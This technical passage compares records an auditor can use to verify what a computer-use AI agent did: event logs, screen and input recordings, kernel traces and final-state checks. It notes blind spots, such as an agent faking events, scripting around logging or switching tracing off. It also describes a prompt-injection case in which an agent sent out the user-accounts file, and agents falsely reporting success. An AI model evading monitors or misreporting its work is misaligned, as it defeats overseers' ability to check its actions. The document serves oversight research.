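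If an agent makes 1,000 claims, 900 true and 100 false, and c (the share of true claims with a matching event) is 0.95, then 45 true claims and 98 false ones have no event. That means 31% of the 143 claims without an event are true. If c is 0.5, 450 true claims have no event, along with the same 98 false ones.

The next table extends the example to other values of c and adds the case where the auditor finds a matching event, which multiplies the odds by c ÷ f.

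| Coverage (c) | Probability that the agent acted, if the event is missing | Probability that the agent acted, if a matching event is present |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.998 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.998 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.997 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.996 |
| 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

An event that matches an action the agent reported is strong evidence that the agent took that action, even if the application raises events for only half of what the agent does. For a missing event to be strong evidence that the agent did not take the action, the application must raise events for nearly all of the agent's actions.

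The right-hand column relies on f being small, which it often isn't. If the program itself ticks "Verified" in nine cases out of ten, f is 0.9. With c at 0.95, a tick in the log raises the probability that the agent ticked the box from 0.90 to only about 0.905. The auditor would need one of the other records used for attribution, such as the marks on simulated clicks.

#### One cause can remove many events

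Repeating the multiplication for every missing event is valid only if each event goes missing independently. Suppose the agent claims 30 changes, c is 0.5 and the log contains none of them. If the losses were independent, the chance of losing all 30 events would be about one in a billion, and the agent would appear to have made everything up. But if the supplier form is a web page and nobody switched on accessibility for page content, that one setting removes all 30 events, and their absence may be hardly more informative than a single missing event.

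Average coverage can mislead in the same way. A coverage of 0.5 could mean that every control raises its event half the time, or that standard text boxes always raise one and the cells of a self-drawn grid never do. In the second case, a missing event from a text box is nearly conclusive evidence that the action didn't happen, and a missing event from the grid is no evidence at all, but a reader relying on the average would treat both as weak evidence. Coverage is therefore most useful when measured for a particular action on a particular control.

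#### Measuring coverage first

A missing event means little until someone has measured the application's coverage. To calculate the coverage rate that Nian and colleagues define, someone has to perform known actions and count the events.

A tester could repeatedly change the account-number field in a test copy of the accounting program and count how many changes reach the log. If about 60 changes all reached the log, a coverage of 0.95 or lower would be unlikely, since the chance of that result would then be under 5%. To estimate f, the tester can leave the field alone while the program loads entries, fills in forms and receives colleagues' updates, and count the matching events that still appear.

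The test should use the same program version, accessibility settings and method of operating the controls as the agent's run, because a simulated click and a command through the accessibility layer may produce different events. A slow recorder could also miss a control's name or value on a busy computer, even if it performed well in a test when the computer was less busy. The operator can also make a known change at the beginning and end of each real run. If either change is missing from the log, the auditor knows the recording was faulty.

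These measurements assume that the agent behaves like the tester. An agent that can run its own code could change the number through a script, which would leave no event and so lower c, or it could raise a value-change event without changing anything, which would increase f. Tests that use only honest actions would not reveal either. If the agent may be trying to deceive the auditor, the measured values apply at best to the actions it took openly.

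## What other independent records add

An action missing from the event log may still have left a trace elsewhere. For example, a screen recording might show the new account number in the field, and the company's database might contain it. An auditor can use four kinds of record that the agent does not have to write: screen recordings, recordings of mouse and keyboard input, kernel traces from the operating system, and inspections of the files and databases after the run.

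### Screen recording

A screen recording shows what a person at the computer would have seen. *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026), which turns human demonstrations into instructions for agents, records the whole screen at 30 frames a second. Such a recording doesn't depend on accessibility descriptions, so it would show the undescribed grid, the floor plan on a canvas and the remote desktop in its window, as well as the text of the dialog box that opened after the press on Save.

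It would not show what the program stored. Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, proves a limit on what anyone can learn from a single screenshot. The proof has a condition: whatever decides the outcome must lie outside the picture, as with a closed mail folder, a configuration file or a saved record that no list displays. The screenshot then gives no information about the outcome beyond what was already known, and

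chance of accepting a failed run = chance of accepting any run × chance that a run fails

Suppose one save in ten fails, and the accounting program returns to the same list of invoices whether or not the server stored the change. If a reviewer accepts 80% of the final screenshots, 8% of all runs will be failures that the reviewer accepted. A stricter reviewer accepts fewer runs of both kinds, but one in ten accepted runs is still a failure.

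This proof depends on its condition, because if the program displays "Could not reach the server", one frame is enough to show that something went wrong. The proof also covers only single frames. A recording that continues until the agent reopens the invoice may show the stored amount, unless the program displays an old copy from memory.

Abrich corrected an earlier result because of a related problem. The first version of the paper reported that agents often duplicated a record they had already saved when they were restarted after a crash, in 10 of 16 runs with one model. But those agents had received only the page's links and form controls, not its text. In a new test, the agents could read the text and keep notes, and none of 32 runs produced a duplicate. The page text had included the saved record before each restarted agent's next save, so in these cases the screen did show that the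 record already existed.

The paper also tests how well a small AI model can use desktop screenshots to separate successful runs from silent failures, in which an agent reports success although the task failed. With only one frame, the model scored 0.523 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A version trained to compare the first and last frames scored 0.79 on four applications it had not seen in training. It caught 52% of the failures and wrongly rejected 7% of the successful runs. Abrich attributes the remaining failures, about 45% of the total, to files, mail folders and settings that the screen did not show. A larger model might catch more of the visible failures, but it would still miss the ones that were not on screen.

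An auditor who uses a screen recording has to trust the program that captured it and the application that drew the picture. Screenshots taken by the harness are part of the self-reported trace. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, a better option is to record the display with software outside the machine. An accessibility listener, by contrast, has to run on the agent's own desktop.

#### Who watches the recording?

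Thirty minutes of video at 30 frames a second is 54,000 frames. Companies will probably use AI models to review many of these recordings, and the models vary widely in reliability. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI judges with human reviewers on recorded web tasks. The paper's own judge, the Universal Verifier, first writes a list of criteria for the task, then selects the most relevant screenshots for each one, so that it doesn't have to examine a long run all at once or rely on the last few frames.

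| Judge | Failed runs accepted, in two sets | Successful runs rejected, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 45% and 60% | 24% and 12% |
| WebJudge | 22% and 40% | 33% and 12% |
| Universal Verifier | 1% and 8% | 32% and 31% |

The two sets contained 140 and 106 runs, and human reviewers' verdicts were the standard. In the first set, the WebVoyager judge accepted 45% of the failed runs. With a newer model it accepted 10% of them, but it rejected 44% of the successful runs. The Universal Verifier's verdicts matched the reviewers' about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other.

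People miss failures in screenshots too. After the reviewers of the second set saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure because the reasoning revealed something they had overlooked. People and the judge both rely on only the recorded run, so if a server discarded a change without displaying an error, they could agree and still be wrong. The tasks also took place on websites, so the error rates may differ for desktop programs.

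### Input recording

An input recording is good evidence of the keypresses, clicks and mouse movements someone made, but poor evidence of which on-screen elements they were using. A typical entry in the *ShowUI-Aloha* log gives the time, the window title and the message "LClick at (491, 224)", so the auditor still has to find out what was at that position.

*Work2Skill* (2026) describes a recorder that combines video, input and accessibility data to do this. To identify the target of a click, it looks for controls whose boundaries contain the click's coordinates. It also works with a remote Linux desktop. The user's Mac records the video and input, while a collector on the Linux desktop reads its controls. The software then converts positions on the Mac's screen into positions on the remote one.

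The match can be wrong if the accessibility data is out of date. Suppose the recorder copies the accessibility tree, a warning then opens over the Save button, and the agent clicks "Ignore" in the warning. The old copy still has the Save button at that position, so the recorder would log a press on Save. *Work2Skill* stores when it sampled the tree, and an auditor can use those times to spot such cases.

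People often type Chinese and Japanese by entering Latin letters and then choosing characters from a list, so the keys they press don't match the text that ends up in the field. The recorder in *AppAgent-Claw* (2026) therefore also stores the resulting text where it can. For controls that an application draws itself and does not describe, it has only the sequence of keys. An accessibility event log would be missing the text in the same controls, so it could not fill this gap.

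The largest gap in an input recording is actions that involve no keyboard or mouse input, such as pressing a button through the accessibility layer with the tools that Liu and colleagues built. The recording also contains typed passwords, so the company has to protect it more carefully than an event log. The auditor has to trust that no other program withheld input from the recorder.

### Kernel-level tracing

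The kernel handles every request to start a program, open a file or connect to another computer, whether or not a window is open. *ProGQL* (2025), a search system for investigating cyberattacks, describes an entry in a system audit log as a link between a process and something it acts on. The entry for a saved invoice might read "accounts.exe, write, invoice-2071.dat". These logs cover much of the work that bypasses the interface. In the module-shadowing trials, file monitoring exposed the planted code.

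The drawback is that an ordinary command can produce hundreds of entries, and none of them gives a reason. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, address this by recording the agent's conversation with the model as well. Their software uses eBPF, a technology for running small, safety-checked programs inside the Linux kernel. It observes the agent from outside in four steps:

1. It reads the messages between the agent and the model at the point where the agent's computer encrypts or decrypts them, so the agent's developer doesn't have to add anything.
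2. It records programs starting, files opening and network connections. To limit the volume, it keeps only entries from the agent's process and the processes descended from it.
3. It links each reply from the model to the activity that follows. It uses the family tree of processes, a time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and matches between the reply and the activity, such as the same file name in both.
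4. It passes the combined record to a second AI model, which looks for suspicious behavior and explains it.

In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions led the agent to a web page containing a hidden command disguised as part of the build. The agent followed the command, reading the file that lists the computer's user accounts and sending it to an outside server. *AgentSight* captured 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model then flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task.

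An auditor can read 37 events in a few minutes, an advantage over the raw log. But this was a single case with a planted attack, and the paper does not measure how often the second model would miss an attack or raise a false alarm during normal work.

Tracing slowed three programming tasks by 2.9% on average, with slowdowns ranging from 0.4% to 4.9%. Each task was run three times in each condition. These figures are rough, since the difference for the shortest task was about one second in 23, but they are low enough that speed is unlikely to be a reason to avoid tracing.

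#### From coding agents to the desktop

Zheng and colleagues tested *AgentSight* on Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, and on a small research agent that searched the web. Neither worked through a graphical interface, which matters for the filter in the second step. When a coding agent runs a command, the new process descends from the agent. But if a desktop agent clicks Save in an accounting program that was already open, the file is written by a program that doesn't descend from the agent, so the filter would probably discard the entry the auditor needs. An operator could add the accounting program to the filter, but then the trace would also include whatever the accountant did in it.

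An agent's work can pass from one program to another through a file. For example, the agent might write 30 account numbers to a spreadsheet file that the accounting program imports an hour later. According to *Agent-Warden* (2026), *AgentSight* does not specify how to follow a file to another program that reads it later. *Agent-Warden* was built to keep these links in the kernel, from the process to the file and from the file to the next program that reads it. It could therefore connect the agent to the import, but an auditor would still have to open the file to see the numbers.

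For desktop agents, the most useful part of *AgentSight* may be its copy of the model's messages. Because this copy is captured outside the harness, it would still contain the model's request for a click that the harness log omits. It would expose the kind of gap that Dai and colleagues found in SWE-agent's records, but it could not rule out that the harness clicked without a request.

The auditor has to trust the kernel and whoever administers the computer. Zheng and colleagues describe their observation points as "tamper-proof", but an agent with administrator rights could switch the tracing off. The software also has to recognize the code library that encrypts the messages, so an agent with its own encryption code might escape the first step.

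Even a perfect kernel trace doesn't show what the activity on the screen meant. It might show that the accounting program sent 2,000 bytes to the company's server, but not that the agent changed the amount on invoice 2071. UIScope joined system events to interface events for this reason.

### Inspection of the final state

The most direct way to check whether a change persisted is to look where the program stores its data. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI verifier that does this after an agent finishes. The verifier first explores the computer to find where the application keeps its data, then turns the task into a list of requirements and chooses how to check each one. It can take a new screenshot, read a file or query a database, but it cannot change anything.

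*VeriCUA* divides evidence into two classes. *Attested* evidence is an observation of the task's state, such as a file's contents or a screenshot taken after the action. *Asserted* evidence is a record of what the agent intended or claimed. An agent's completion message is asserted, so a verifier can use it to decide where to look but not to establish that a requirement was met. For the invoice, the verifier would check the database after reading "I saved the new amount", but would accept only the 1,250 stored there as proof.

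When the verifier can inspect the computer, one confirmation from stored data is enough to mark a requirement as met. To mark it as unmet, the verifier needs two separate checks that contradict it, because a single failed search may only mean the verifier looked in the wrong folder. Otherwise, the requirement stays unknown, and the verifier may decline to give a verdict.

Sun and colleagues compared this method on 361 OSWorld tasks with a judge that made a single pass over the instruction and the final screenshot. Both methods ran on the same AI model.

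| | *VeriCUA* | Single-pass judge |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs accepted as successes | 13.9% | 27.9% |
| Successful runs recognized | 71.3% | 75.0% |
| Runs with a verdict | 78% | 100% |
| Correct verdicts, among runs with one | 88.7% | 73.4% |

Part of the improvement comes from undecided runs, which the false-positive rate counts as rejections. That suits an auditor, who can have a person review the undecided 22%. *VeriCUA* may also be better than its false-positive rate suggests. It accepted 28 runs that OSWorld's own checker had marked as failures, and the checker was wrong about roughly 18 of them.

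In a separate test on Android phones, a verifier with access only to the interface reached a verdict in 45% of runs. When it could also read files and databases, it reached a verdict in 82%, and every additional correct verdict relied on that stored data. It accepted three failed runs in each case.

Abrich's software runs similar checks while the agent is still working, and it records how thoroughly it checked each save. The weakest check looks at the screen after the save, a stronger one reopens the record, and the strongest reads the database. On 16 tasks in ERPNext, an open-source business program with accounting functions, an agent without these checks reported success in five runs that had failed. With the checks, the software certified the 13 runs that succeeded and none of the three that failed. A sample of 16 is too small to rule out chance. Abrich runs the company that sells the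 software, so an independent test would be valuable.

In 105 runs over Windows remote desktop, Abrich's software never saved to the wrong record, but its screen checks stopped 40 runs unnecessarily. The causes included shifts of one or two pixels and a blinking text cursor. The database check was right in all 50 runs where it returned a verdict. If an agent works through a remote desktop, the auditor should therefore ask for database access before relying on automatic comparison of screen images.

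#### What the final state leaves out

*VeriCUA* deliberately ignores how the agent reached the result. Its instructions to the model for recorded runs include "if the end-state is right, the route does not matter." This is sensible for judging whether an agent completed a task, but an auditor may need to know whether it skipped an approval.

Comparing the final state with a record of the state before the run can reveal extra changes. In one Android task, an agent that had to record one video recorded three and claimed success. The verifier found the extra clips in the phone's media storage. An operator could likewise copy the supplier table before the agent starts, so the auditor can see which of the 30 account numbers changed. Unless the database keeps a history, the comparison won't show who changed them or whether a number changed several times in between.

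If a colleague edits invoice 2071 before the auditor looks at it, the stored amount is no longer evidence of what the agent left there. In the Android tests, Sun and colleagues saved a copy of the phone's state after each run and inspected the copy. An auditor has to trust whoever made such a copy, or the database administrator if the auditor queries the live database instead.

### Which record answers which question

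| Record | What it shows | What it misses | Whom the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | Named controls, their values and the order of changes | Work outside the interface; undescribed controls | The applications and whoever runs the recorder |
| Screen recording | Everything displayed, including warnings and undescribed controls | Stored data; work without a visible effect | The applications and whoever runs the capture program |
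| Input recording | Keys, clicks and their positions | The control that was hit; controls operated without input | Whoever runs the recorder, and other programs that can withhold input |
| Kernel-level trace | Programs, files and network connections | The meaning of a change on the screen | The kernel and the computer's administrator |
| Final state | What persisted | The route, the cause and anything undone | The database's administrator, or whoever copied the data |

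For the invoice, the event log shows that the amount field went from 1,150 to 1,250 and that something activated the Save button. A screen recording adds the text of the dialog box that opened afterwards, which the event log does not contain. The input recording shows whether the agent typed or pasted the amount, if it used the keyboard. A kernel-level trace that includes the accounting program shows whether it then wrote to a file or contacted the server. Only the stored invoice shows whether the amount is now 1,250. If the dialog box said "This period is closed. Save anyway?" and the stored amount is still 1,150, the auditor can be fairly confident that the agent stopped at the question.

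The records can share faults. An operator who runs all of them could alter all of them, and a mislabeled button could appear under the wrong name in both the event log and the output of an input recorder that looks up controls. *EnvOS* keeps separate evidence for the page a server sent, the observation the model received, the change in the data and the final commit. An auditor can also keep evidence separate by noting which record supports each finding.

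### What the event log adds to the others

An event log's main advantage is that it records the name of what changed. The other records may contain a pixel position, a picture of a form or the name of a database file, and someone has to work out that each concerns the supplier's account number. If the accounting program describes its controls, the event log contains the text "Account number", which an auditor can search for.

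Sun and colleagues provide the nearest measurement of what accessibility data adds to screenshots. They gave *VeriCUA* 715 recorded runs on websites, without access to the websites' stored data. Its checks settled 33% of the runs with screenshots alone and 75% when accessibility trees were added. Overall accuracy stayed at 80%, because the verifier fell back on a quick first judgment for the runs it could not settle. The trees therefore let it cite evidence for more verdicts but did not make more of them correct. With trees alone it settled 85%, but accuracy dropped to 76.7%, which is a good reason to keep some screenshots. The test used snapshots of the tree rather than events, so it provides little evidence about the value of recording changes in order.

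That order matters when an agent corrects its own mistake. If the agent saved a stranger's account number and replaced it with the right one a minute later, the final state contains only the right number. A kernel-level trace may contain two writes to the same database. A screen recording probably shows both numbers, but a reviewer has to find the right seconds of video. The event log has one line for each change, both with the same field name, as long as the recorder read each value in time.

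The log also takes little storage. Yang and colleagues collected events with UIScope that took up roughly 3 KB each, including the accessibility tree. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that a thousand archived screenshots take up hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes. If each of an agent's thousand steps raised ten events, the event log would need about 30 MB at UIScope's rate. A company could keep the log for years, even after deleting the video.

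The event log can also reduce how much video a company has to keep. A recorder could save a screenshot whenever a dialog box opens or something activates a button, and crop it to the relevant window. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends cropping images and removing personal data from them before storage, to save space and protect privacy. But a recorder that takes screenshots only in response to events would miss the same undescribed controls as the event log, so it should also take screenshots at regular intervals.

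To use the records together, an auditor has to compare them in both directions, as Zhao and colleagues recommend for an agent's log and an independent one. Suppose the database has 30 changed account numbers and the event log has 28 matching value changes. The auditor first checks each database change against the event log and finds two with no matching event, perhaps because the agent used a script, which a kernel-level trace could confirm. The auditor then checks each value change in the event log against the database. If the database has no matching change, the agent may never have saved the entry, or the server may have rejected it.
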